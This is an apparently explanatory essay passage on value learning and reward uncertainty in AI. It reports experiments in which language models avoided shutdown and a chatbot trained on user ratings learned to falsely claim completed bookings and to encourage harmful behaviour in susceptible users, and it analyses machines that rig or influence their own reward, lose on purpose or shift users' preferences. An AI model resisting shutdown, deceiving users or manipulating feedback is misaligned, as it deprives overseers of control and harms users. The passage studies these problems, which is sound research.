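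The argument from uncertainty applies here too, so even a machine that has learned nearly everything should take an urgent request seriously if a catastrophe is possible, like the robot in the last section that was 99% sure of its plan and still asked. This holds only if the machine counts the catastrophe as a loss. Carey's faulty robot would count it as a gain, so a warning that made it seem more likely would only encourage the robot. Thorstad replies that an agent that sometimes fails to do what we want is very different from one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning, and that anyone who expects the second kind has to argue for it.

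Experiments on language models give some support to both sides. Thorstad reports that Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, avoided the shutdown in 88–95% of runs. When told to allow it, o3 avoided it in 2% of runs and GPT-5 in 0%, but Grok 4 did so in 72%. Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs when the instructions put shutdown above every other instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply, which suggests that much of it came from confusion about the instructions. None of these tasks involved serious harm, so they are weak evidence of what a model would do if it had a strong reason to keep going.

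## Can the machine influence the reward it is meant to learn?

A machine that learns from people can affect what it learns. It might choose whom to ask, or phrase a question to get the answer it prefers, while the person's real reward function stays the same. It might also change what the person wants. Correct Bayesian inference removes the incentive to steer the answers, but it doesn't determine which preferences a machine should serve when its actions can change them.

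### Choosing whom to ask

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot is cooking dinner for Clara. She wants either pasta or a roast, and the robot gives each a probability of one half. The robot is better at cooking pasta, so pasta is worth 10 if she wants it, while a roast is worth 6 if she wants that. The wrong dish is worth 0. To ask what Clara wants, the robot can go to Ann, who always says "pasta", or Bob, who always says "roast", or it can phone Clara, who will tell the truth.

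| What the robot does | Expected reward if it adopts the answer as Clara's reward function | Expected reward if it treats the answer as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asks nobody | 5 | 5 |
| Asks Ann | 10 | 5 |
| Asks Bob | 6 | 5 |
| Phones Clara | 8 | 8 |

A robot that adopts the answer as its goal asks Ann, because her answer gives it a goal it can easily meet. It expects the dinner to be worth 10, but Clara wants pasta only half the time, so the dinner is worth 5 on average. A robot that treats the answer as evidence knows that Ann would say "pasta" whatever Clara wanted. Its posterior would stay at one half, so it would gain nothing by asking Ann. The same is true of Bob, so this robot phones Clara.

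More generally, no question can move a Bayesian robot's probabilities in a direction it can predict. For any question q, the average posterior is

Σ P(answer | q) × P(θ | answer, q) = Σ P(answer, θ | q) = P(θ | q) = P(θ), summing over the answers

In the earlier kitchen example, seeing which container the owner reaches for moves the probability of coffee from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1. The two results are equally likely, so the average is still 0.5. However much the robot chooses to learn, it can't choose what it will conclude on average. The last step of the derivation assumes that asking the question doesn't change θ.

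These averages use the robot's own model of how people answer, so they hold even if the model is wrong. A robot that mistakenly trusts Ann will draw the wrong conclusion from her answer, but it has no reason to expect "pasta" beforehand. The incentive to steer appears when a robot predicts answers with one model and interprets them with another. Suppose it is certain that Ann will say "pasta", but its learning rule treats her as 90% reliable. It then expects a reward of 9 from asking her and only 8 from phoning Clara.

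Armstrong called this kind of steering *motivated value selection* in 2015. Suppose the agent from the earlier example, which can make one cake or cause three deaths, has worked out that its programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split and causing three deaths is worth 1.5, so it avoids the question. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would give up some reward to ask.

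Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls "conservation of expected ethics", which says that no action may change the expected probability that a given set of values is correct. The rule must also hold given any fact about the world. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, doesn't yet know which is easier to make, and expects to hear that the harder option is the right one. The expected probability that cake is right is 0.5 whether or not the agent asks, but it prefers not to ask because asking lowers its expected reward from 1.5 to 1. An agent that obeyed the full rule would already believe that the harder option was right, so it would gain nothing by avoiding the question.

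### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) formalized these ideas as two properties in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. Let h be everything the machine has done and seen by the end of a task. Given h, a learning procedure assigns a probability P(R | h) to each reward function R.

The procedure is *uninfluenceable* if there is a fixed rule P(R | μ) that links each possible environment μ to reward functions, so that

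P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summing over environments

The machine's actions can then affect what it finds out about the environment, but not which reward function the environment implies.

The procedure is *unriggable* if the machine's policy π makes no difference to the reward function it expects to end up with on average. In symbols, the quantity

Σ P(h | π) × P(R | h) × R, summing over h and R

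must be the same for every π, and this must hold from every point in the task onwards. Every uninfluenceable procedure is unriggable, for the same reason that Clara's robot couldn't expect to shift its own probabilities.

Their example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer. They simulated this in a small grid, where the child could collect money, worth 10 to a future banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a future doctor. Each step subtracted 0.1 from the reward. They treated the mother's answer as correct, and compared the child with an agent that pursued whatever career the mother would recommend if asked.

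| What the parents would say | Type of learning | What the child does | Reward the child expects | Reward by the mother's answer | Reward of the comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Riggable | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Unriggable but influenceable | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
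| Both the same, equally likely to be either | Uninfluenceable | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the child knows what the mother will say but still walks over to hear it, because the learning rule responds only to spoken answers. In the second row, the child knows that either parent would say "doctor" and avoids them both, because the money is still worth 5 to a child who hasn't asked.

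A riggable procedure can even make a machine choose an action that is worse by every standard it is considering. Suppose asking the mother subtracts 1 from the reward in either career. The child still asks her, because a banker's 10 − 1 = 9 is more than a doctor's 1, even though asking the father would have been better by 1 in either career.

Unriggable procedures can't cause this certain loss, but they can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a machine plays white or black at chess, and its reward is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward, so that the reward is for the other side to win. The chance that the reward will be for white to win is one half either way, so the procedure is unriggable. But losing at chess is much easier than winning, so the machine reverses the reward and loses on purpose.

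Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable procedure, they can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, if they can enlarge the set of possible environments. The two procedures then lead to the same behaviour. So an uninfluenceable procedure could also make the machine lose at chess, if its rule P(R | μ) were strange enough. Designers therefore need both a guarantee that the machine can't influence the reward and a sensible rule for what the facts imply about it.

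They suggest making any procedure uninfluenceable by defining the reward in terms of what would have happened without the machine's interference. A machine told to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now can write its own. If its instructions instead refer to what the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the machine on, it learns nothing about its goal by writing a message there. The comparison agent in the table works this way.

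A procedure that people can modify while the machine is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance to prevent rigging. That is a problem for anyone who wants to keep correcting the machine. Armstrong's 2015 paper offers an alternative that extends utility indifference from shutdown to changes of values. But an agent built this way would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now.

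### When the person changes

If the machine's action can change θ, the expected-posterior argument no longer shows that the person is protected. Neth notes that the theorem about free information assumes that learning does not change a person's utilities. When Rob suggests an expensive hotel, the suggestion might change Alice's preferences, and Rob might have an incentive to make them easier to satisfy. Neth adds that this problem would remain even if Rob always let Alice switch it off.

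Preferences that change for other reasons are easier to handle. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow a different preference in every round, as long as the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. If an adversary could choose each preference in response to the play so far, no learning algorithm could guarantee that the average regret would shrink to zero. In one game with three possible preferences and two human actions, the average regret stays at 1/6 per round or more. People aren't adversaries, so this worst-case limit doesn't predict how an ordinary user would fare.

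In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model the machine's influence directly. In their *dynamic reward MDP*, θ can change at every step, with probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) that depend on the machine's action. θ covers anything that affects how a person evaluates events, including beliefs and emotions.

In one example, a system can show a user conspiracy theories or do nothing. The user at first rates seeing a conspiracy theory at −100, but seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at 100. If the system then does nothing for a step, he returns to his original views. The table compares four objectives over three steps and assumes that doing nothing is always worth 0 to him.

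| Objective | Whose preferences count | Total for showing conspiracy theories at every step | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | θ₀ at every step | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Do nothing |
| Real-time reward | θₜ at step t | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Show them |
| Final reward | The last θ at every step | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | Show them |
| Agreement of all selves | Every θ the person could have | −300 for one θ, 300 for the other | Do nothing |

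The initial-reward objective looks sensible here, but only because of the preferences the user starts with. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, a system optimizing it would show him conspiracy theories forever, and convert him again if he recovered. The objective can also favor changing someone. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. If an assistant motivates him to become one, he will hate it and rate each step of that life at −10. By his initial preferences, the assistant should still push him into poetry and keep him there.

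The last objective in the table allows a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. It also rules out a policy if another would be better for one version and no worse for the rest. This protects all the person's possible selves, but often leaves the machine unable to act. Suppose the system instead offers Italian lessons to someone who dreads the first one and would love the rest. With the same numbers, the objective still selects doing nothing, though many people would want the lessons. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story can change our view of the influence even when the mathematics stays the same.

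They compare eight objectives, and each one either permits undesirable influence in some case or is too cautious to be useful. One scores events by the preferences the person would have developed without the machine. This avoids freezing the person's initial preferences, but a machine with this objective would not aim to help those preferences develop in better ways than they would have on their own, and it would still push the reluctant poet.

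Shortening the machine's planning horizon helps only sometimes. Under real-time reward, converting the user to conspiracy theories increases the reward only from the third step, so a system that plans one step ahead has no incentive to do it. But such a system may choose clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. For a class of simple cases with one irreversible change of preferences, Carroll and colleagues prove that a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to cause the change if the machine can earn a higher average reward after the change than without it.

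*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes using people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about how their own preferences may change. The system improves its estimate of the person's well-being, within limits on how far it may shift their preferences or beliefs. This would let someone welcome Italian lessons and refuse conspiracy theories. The approach would work less well if the system could also shift the meta-preferences.

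### Do trained systems do this?

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained on clicks roughly maximise real-time reward, and that RLHF resembles maximising final reward, since annotators judge an answer after reading it. Their argument is theoretical, but experiments on chatbots have shown that training a model on feedback can teach it to manipulate that feedback.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot's booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see this. The chatbot learned to claim it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, some simulated users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when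 only 2% of users did so, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving the others suitable advice.

Adding safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes led the chatbot to subtler manipulation. In most of these cases, the chatbot influenced the feedback users gave. It came closest to changing the users themselves in a setting where it nudged undecided users into a harmful act that they then enjoyed, which raised their later ratings. Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic.

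In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to classify 1.5 million conversations between real users and Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common severe problem, appearing in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Users who handed over moral judgements nearly always asked for the verdict themselves and rarely disputed it.

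They also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted against their own values. A system trained on such ratings could therefore learn to mislead people in ways they don't notice.

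But a training signal can differ from raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into such behaviour, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a standard preference model to pick the best answer to each prompt. This didn't change the share of problematic answers much.

The study measures potential effects on users more than actual ones. It looks at each conversation separately and had no comparison group, so it can't show that Claude changed anyone's lasting preferences. In the main sample, the researchers found no confirmed case of distorted value judgements, though they could have detected one only if the user had recognised it in the same conversation.

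Influencing feedback can also be useful. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies interfaces meant to make people's comparisons better fit the learner's model of them, without changing their underlying reward. In one experiment, the researchers changed only the question they asked. If θ stays the same, a better fit should make the inference more accurate.

None of these experiments tested a system that keeps explicit probabilities over θ. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's score depends on the person's true reward rather than their feedback. This argument handles the booking example well, because if θ records that the user wants a ticket, a false claim to have bought one earns no reward, however pleased the user is. An assistant may still limit what a person sees for other reasons,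 as earlier examples showed. The argument is weaker for a trained system that only approximates Bayesian inference, since it may predict people's answers in one way and interpret them in another.

It also doesn't cover changes in the person, because Laidlaw and colleagues draw θ once, at the start of each game. Suppose a user refuses conspiracy videos on ten evenings, comes to like them after one plays automatically, and then watches them on the next forty. The machine considers two hypotheses, that he values these videos 1 more or 1 less than other videos, with equal priors and β = 1. After the fifty evenings, its odds that he likes them are e³⁰, more than ten trillion to one. Since its θ can't change, it concludes that he has liked them all along and that the ten refusals were mistakes.

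## Is there one reward function to be found?

So far, we have assumed that the person has a reward function, even if it can change from one evening to the next, and that only the machine is unsure about θ. Bayes' rule builds this assumption in, because the machine's probabilities over θ always add up to 1. Evidence can shift probability from one reward function to another, but it can't make the machine less certain that the person has one, even if they don't. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) calls the assumption of a utility function the deepest problem with IRL and assistance games.

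### What a utility function requires

A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Their preferences must therefore be *complete*, meaning that for any two outcomes, they either prefer one or find the two exactly equal. They must also be consistent, so someone who prefers coffee to tea and tea to water must prefer coffee to water. A reward function requires more, because it splits the value of everything that happens into a sum of rewards for single steps. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a reward function can't express the wish to keep a promise unless each state includes a record of the promise.

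The philosopher Joseph Raz gave a well-known case, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, in which completeness seems to fail. Someone can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the careers were equally good, worth 10 each, a small pay rise would lift the legal career to 10.1 and make it better than the musical one. But a small pay rise doesn't seem enough to do that. So the careers aren't equally good, and no pair of numbers describes their values. Philosophers call this the *small improvement argument*.

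Some philosophers reply that one career is better and the person doesn't know which. Others, including John Broome, think "better" is vague, like "bald", and that this is a borderline case. Ruth Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they aren't equal, but argues that we can still compare them. She says they are *on a par*, like Mozart and Michelangelo in creativity. Her argument uses a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. We can compare Mozart with that last sculptor, and Chang doubts that one small step back up the series could make comparison impossible.

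These replies have different consequences for a machine's designer. If the person is only ignorant, there is a θ to find, though they can't report it. If "better" is vague, several values of θ are equally acceptable, and no evidence will show that one of them is the right one. If the careers are on a par, or nobody can compare them at all, then any θ that gives each career a single number is wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite two experimental studies as evidence that real people have incomplete preferences.

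### A missing preference can look like a mistake

An ordinary value learner would treat the better of the two careers as an unknown to be learned. Suppose it thinks law could be better than music by anything from −10 to 10, with every value equally likely (these numbers, and those in the next example, are invented). It then expects an answer to "Which is better?" to be worth 2.5, so it has reason to keep asking a question the person can't answer. If it has to act without an answer, and the law firm offers a bonus worth 1, it picks law because the bonus raises law's expected value above music's, even though its probabilities have barely changed.

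When a person is forced to choose, their inconsistent answers can look like errors, as in the earlier example of the two flats. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* models the inconsistency with two utility functions, which the person weighs slightly differently each time.

Suppose a person is choosing between a career in law, which scores 6 for security and 2 for fulfilment, and one in music, which scores 2 and 6. If the weight they put on security varies around one half, with a standard deviation of 0.1, they pick law half the time. A pay rise that lifts law's security score to 6.2 increases this only to about 55%. But if they choose between law with the rise and law without it, they take the rise every time. A Boltzmann-rational person with a single utility function would pick law with the rise about 55% of the time in both cases,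 because music and law without the rise would have equal utility.

People's choices can therefore give evidence of incomplete preferences. This evidence isn't proof, because people may also make fewer errors when two options are easy to compare. Letting people keep both options gives better evidence. In a simulation in the same paper, a program was given 100 choices in which the person could do this, and it recovered both utility functions well enough to reproduce the choices.

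Spizzirri argues that keeping several objectives only postpones the problem, since the machine must eventually act by weighing them, picking arbitrarily or asking a person. This objection is serious for a content moderation system, which has to trade free expression against safety too often to ask a person each time. It matters less when someone is choosing a career, because the machine can describe both options and leave the decision to them. Chang recommends something similar in *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell. She wants AI systems to recognise hard choices and present them to people, who can then settle them by committing to one option.

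Recognising a hard choice may itself be difficult. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents built on multi-objective optimisation can't identify incommensurable options. Checking whether each option is better in some respect isn't enough, because a buyer may find it easy to choose between two flats even when one is cheaper and the other sunnier.

### The reasons behind a preference

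Even complete preferences would leave out some of what a machine needs to know. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that IRL recovers how much a person values an outcome in total, but not why. Miriam gets a flu vaccine because she doesn't want flu. An IRL program might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. The paper instead gives the value of an outcome o as

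V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x), summing over the outcomes x that o affects

where r(o) is the value of o for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is the difference o makes to the expected value of x. If having flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and she thinks the vaccine lowers her risk from 20% to 5%, being vaccinated is worth 15. All of this comes from its impact. A machine that knows only the total will book the vaccine again when she is already immune, and won't think to warn her that a colleague is ill.

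This criticism is fair to a machine whose states record vaccinations but not illness, but less fair to IRL in general. If the states include flu, and the machine is given Miriam's beliefs about the vaccine, then "she dislikes flu" is one of its hypotheses. In a year when the vaccine doesn't work, that hypothesis makes different predictions from "she likes being vaccinated". The difficulty is largely the one that potential shaping creates, where behaviour in a single setting doesn't separate what people enjoy now from what they expect later.

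Knowing a person's reasons is most useful for predicting how they will react to things they have never encountered. In one of de Font-Reaulx's examples, we can be confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, even though we have never seen the cousin avoid one. We infer it from other things the cousin presumably values, such as health.

The same kind of inference helps with another of Spizzirri's objections, that AI systems change the world until the values they learned no longer fit it. Suppose designers train a system to be transparent, which they define as giving clear explanations. It later becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't match how it reached its answers, and their definition doesn't distinguish these from accurate ones. But people presumably wanted clear explanations so they could know what the system was doing. A machine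 that had inferred this could work out that convincing but false explanations don't serve that purpose.

Some reasons rest on false beliefs, though. In another of de Font-Reaulx's examples, a person values smoking only because they think it is almost harmless. Correctly inferring both the preference and the belief behind it might not settle whether a machine should bring the person cigarettes.

### Norms for a role

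Observing the smoker for longer won't answer that question. Spizzirri argues that value learning in general treats facts about what people do as norms for what a machine should do. This criticism extends the earlier argument that we can't tell values from mistakes by behaviour alone. On this view, a designer who assumes that people have utility functions is already taking a position on what matters.

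Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role, as a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should try to be a good assistant. It would stay unsure about what the user wants, leave hard choices to them, put their deeper values ahead of a passing request, and refuse to harm other people. They think RLHF already works somewhat like this, because annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than how much they would personally like it.

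The proposal handles cases that better inference can't. Someone's complete and well-informed preferences might include hurting a neighbour, and a machine that had learned them exactly still shouldn't help with that. But an assistant can't be helpful without finding out what its user wants, so it still needs something like θ. Norms can also conflict, and "be helpful and harmless" doesn't settle what to do when an answer would be both useful and dangerous. Designers also can't determine by observation which norms to choose, so the objection about facts and norms applies equally to learning norms from people's judgements and learning rewards from their behaviour.

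### What θ can cover

A defender of reward uncertainty can accept much of this and still keep θ as a modelling device. θ doesn't have to correspond to anything in the person's head, as long as a machine that uses it helps people better than one that doesn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that a single reward is often adequate for narrow tasks. People buying groceries or planning a trip readily trade quality against price and time against comfort, and they usually know how.

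For harder cases, designers can put more into θ. It can be a pair of utility functions, which leaves some options unranked, or it can record what the smoker would want if their beliefs were accurate. It can also include the context, so that one person has different rewards at work and at home. But a machine that adds up rewards across contexts will favor contexts with higher rewards. If easy errands bring a reward of 10 and difficult ones 4, the machine gains by persuading its owner to ask only for easy errands.

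A prior can cover several theories of what a person values, but then the machine needs a way to compare them. Suppose someone has promised to visit their aunt but would have more fun at a party. Suppose also that the machine assigns a probability of 0.7 to the theory that only their enjoyment counts, and 0.3 to the theory that only keeping promises counts.

| | Enjoyment theory (0.7) | Promise theory (0.3) | Expected value | Expected value if the promise theory's numbers are halved |
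|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the aunt | 2 | 10 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Go to the party | 5 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Halving every number in the promise theory changes what the machine does, even though the theory still recommends the same actions. Observing how the person behaves under either theory alone wouldn't reveal the right exchange rate between the two. The designer has to choose one, which reintroduces the common scale that critics said didn't exist.

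A more flexible θ is also harder to identify. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that a utility function over whole histories can simply reward whatever the person did, as the greedy planner's reward does in the chess example. The guarantees are weaker too. With one utility function, a robot never does worse by deferring to a rational person, but with several, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves only that neither acting at once nor doing nothing is clearly better than deferring, because the robot may be unable to rank the three options.

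### Several people, one machine

Even if every person had a complete reward function, a household might not have one. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to N people. Each has a private reward function R_h, and the designer chooses a *social welfare function* W to combine them, such as the sum of everyone's rewards or the reward of whoever is worst off. The robot starts out unsure of the individual reward functions and tries to maximise W(R₁, …, R_N). Each person still tries to maximise their own reward, so the people no longer share the robot's objective.

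The robot can't observe which W to use either. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that W has to be a weighted sum if the machine and all the people maximise expected utility and the machine prefers whatever everyone prefers. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues emphasise, it assumes that everybody's preferences are complete.

A thermostat example shows why people might mislead the robot. Maya would like 18 degrees and Leo would like 22, and each loses the square of the distance from their ideal. The sum of their rewards is highest at the average, 20 degrees, where each loses 4. If Leo says he wants 26, the robot sets the thermostat to 22. Leo then loses nothing and Maya loses 16, so the total loss doubles. Maya can respond by asking for 14, which brings the temperature back to 20 but leaves the robot wrong about what they both want.

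Demonstrations work like votes here, so Fickinger and colleagues can apply theorems about voting. Allan Gibbard proved one in 1973 about rules that give everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do. If people care much less about the demonstrations themselves than about what the robot does later, a robot that never chooses at random can follow such a rule only by limiting itself to two possible outcomes or letting one person decide. The theorem assumes that people could want anything, but preferences about a thermostat are more limited. With three housemates, the robot could use the middle request. Nobody can get a better result by lying under this rule, though it won't always give the highest total reward.

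Fickinger and colleagues also tested a robot that pools two people's demonstrations on a small grid and applies maximum-entropy IRL. The first person cared about two features of the squares. When the second person cared about one of those features, the first person did best by demonstrating honestly. When the second person cared only about a third feature, the researchers' program found a misleading demonstration that served the first person better than an honest one.

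People have less reason to lie when lying reduces their own reward. In another version of the game, people first choose options and receive the rewards themselves, and then the robot makes one choice for everybody. If someone values their favourite option at 0.5 and the next best at 0.3, each false choice loses them at least 0.2. Three false choices lose them at least 0.6, and the robot's choice can be worth at most 0.5 to them, so they can't gain overall by making three. This deterrent disappears if the robot makes thousands of choices, as most robots would.

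Even honest choices may reveal too little about how strongly people prefer one option to another. If two housemates slightly prefer curry to pasta and the third is allergic to curry, a list of favourites won't show that pasta is the better dinner. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, for this reason, a robot serving several perfectly rational people can keep losing reward at every step, which doesn't happen when it serves only one such person.

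### Annotators who disagree

RLHF has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because companies usually fit one reward model to comparisons from many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines *hidden context* as anything that affects the comparisons but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity. The paper proves that with unlimited data, the fitted reward ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often it beats the others on average.

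"Distributional Preference Learning" describes a chatbot that helps students apply to college. It can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and find this information slightly annoying, so that it is worth −1 to them compared with other content, and that it is worth 10 to the other 20%. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But only 20% of the comparisons favour it, so a reward model with the rationality parameter β set to 1 scores it at log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4, relative to other content. The model treats the two groups as one person who mostly dislikes the information.

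More comparisons wouldn't help. If the information were worth only 2 to the low-income students, its average value would be −0.4, and the chatbot would be right to leave it out. The comparisons would be exactly the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method that uses only such comparisons can always rank answers by their average value. (The ranking does come out right if people's differences amount to the same kind of random noise for every answer.)

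Annotators can also gain by lying under Borda count. Suppose three of five annotators rank a blunt answer first, a gentle one second and a rambling one last. The other two rank the gentle answer first, the blunt one second and the rambling one last. The blunt answer wins 60% of its comparisons with the gentle one and all of those with the rambling one, so it averages 80%, while the gentle answer averages 70%. If the two annotators falsely claim to prefer the rambling answer to the blunt one, the blunt answer's average falls to 60% and the gentle answer wins.

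*Distributional preference learning*, the alternative that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. In a simple version, the model learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and predicts that people will prefer a to b with probability

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The ensembles described earlier also produce a spread of scores, but theirs mainly reflects a shortage of data. The spread here reflects disagreement between people or standards, so it can remain however much data the model sees.

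In a synthetic test, each option had a number a between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth a to everyone. Options at 0.8 or above were worth either 2a or nothing, with equal probability, depending on a hidden factor. Every option was therefore worth a on average. But the option at 0.9 won only half its comparisons, which gave it the same Borda count as the option at 0.4. An ordinary reward model closely followed the Borda count. The distributional model gave options above 0.8 a wide spread of possible values, correctly showing where the hidden factor mattered.

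Siththaranjan and colleagues then used a real dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested reward models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Training data and scoring | Jailbreaks where the model preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
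| Helpfulness only, one score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, one score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average of a distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, bottom 1% of a distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distribution helped only when the researchers scored answers by its low end. A helpful but dangerous answer has a high average score but a poor low end, so this rule rejects it. The model did this without data on which standard each annotator had used.

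A cautious rule suits jailbreaks, but it wouldn't necessarily help the students. If most users find the grant information a nuisance, a rule that focuses on the low end of its reward distribution would favor leaving it out. Designers can use a wide spread to detect the disagreement and then ask users about their income or plans, but they can't use it to decide whose view should count for more.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that how much weight each person's view gets should depend on the question. To judge whether a chatbot's answer is demeaning, designers might give more weight to the people it targets. To decide whether a chatbot may copy published stories, they might give copyright holders a veto, even if most users would enjoy the stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people an AI system affects to negotiate the standards it follows, since people can often agree on a rule without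 agreeing on how to rank every outcome. Because nobody can negotiate every case in advance, they suggest that systems could sometimes follow the norms people would have agreed on. A system would have to infer those norms, and it could also get them wrong.
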